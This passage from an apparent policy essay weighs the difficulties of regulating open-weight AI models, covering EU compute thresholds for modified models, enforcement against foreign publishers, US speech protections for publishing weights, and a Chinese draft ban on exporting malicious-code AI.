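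People who adapt existing models are a bigger group. Hugging Face has more than 113,000 models built or modified from Qwen alone, according to the American Action Forum. Requiring tests for each one would in effect ban most of them. The Commission's guidelines avoid this by treating someone as the developer of a new model only if the changes take more than a third of the original's training computation. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek used to train V3. But removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so the rule also exempts the most dangerous changes. The government would have to rely on the original developer's worst-case test to anticipate them.

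Mandatory testing with a high threshold would still let most small developers release weights. It could amount to a ban for a company with a strong open model and little money, such as a start-up that post-trains K3 for security work. If the government required safeguards that nobody can remove, the rule would be a ban for every open developer.

### Models published abroad

Gao notes that the AI Act applies to foreign developers who offer their models in the EU. A Chinese company that puts weights on a website open to Europeans is probably covered, but collecting a fine from it would be difficult if it has no European customers or property. The Commission has more influence over a developer that also sells API access in Europe, or over the website.

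American rules can bind American hosts, businesses and public offices, but they can't stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing. Even within the United States, a law against publishing weights might conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a licence to publish the source code of encryption software, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is, because people can't read them, and American courts have not settled whether the same protection applies.

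A rule that binds only domestic developers can also shift risky releases to other countries. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in developing them. Developers already base most of their new adaptations on Chinese models. If an American company had to withhold a model while an equally capable Chinese one was available, the US would gain little safety and lose a domestic supplier. The argument is weaker for a model that would clearly be the best open one in the world, because withholding it would delay everyone's access to its abilities, including attackers' access.

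Only the country where a developer works can reliably stop a release before it happens. For most of the strongest open models, that country is China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because they endanger it too. The October draft suggests some common ground on cyberattacks as well. It would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code. One reason, the ministry's spokesperson said, is that non-state groups might get hold of the technology. The draft doesn't make clear whether the ban would cover a general model like GLM-5.3, which can write attack code among many other things.
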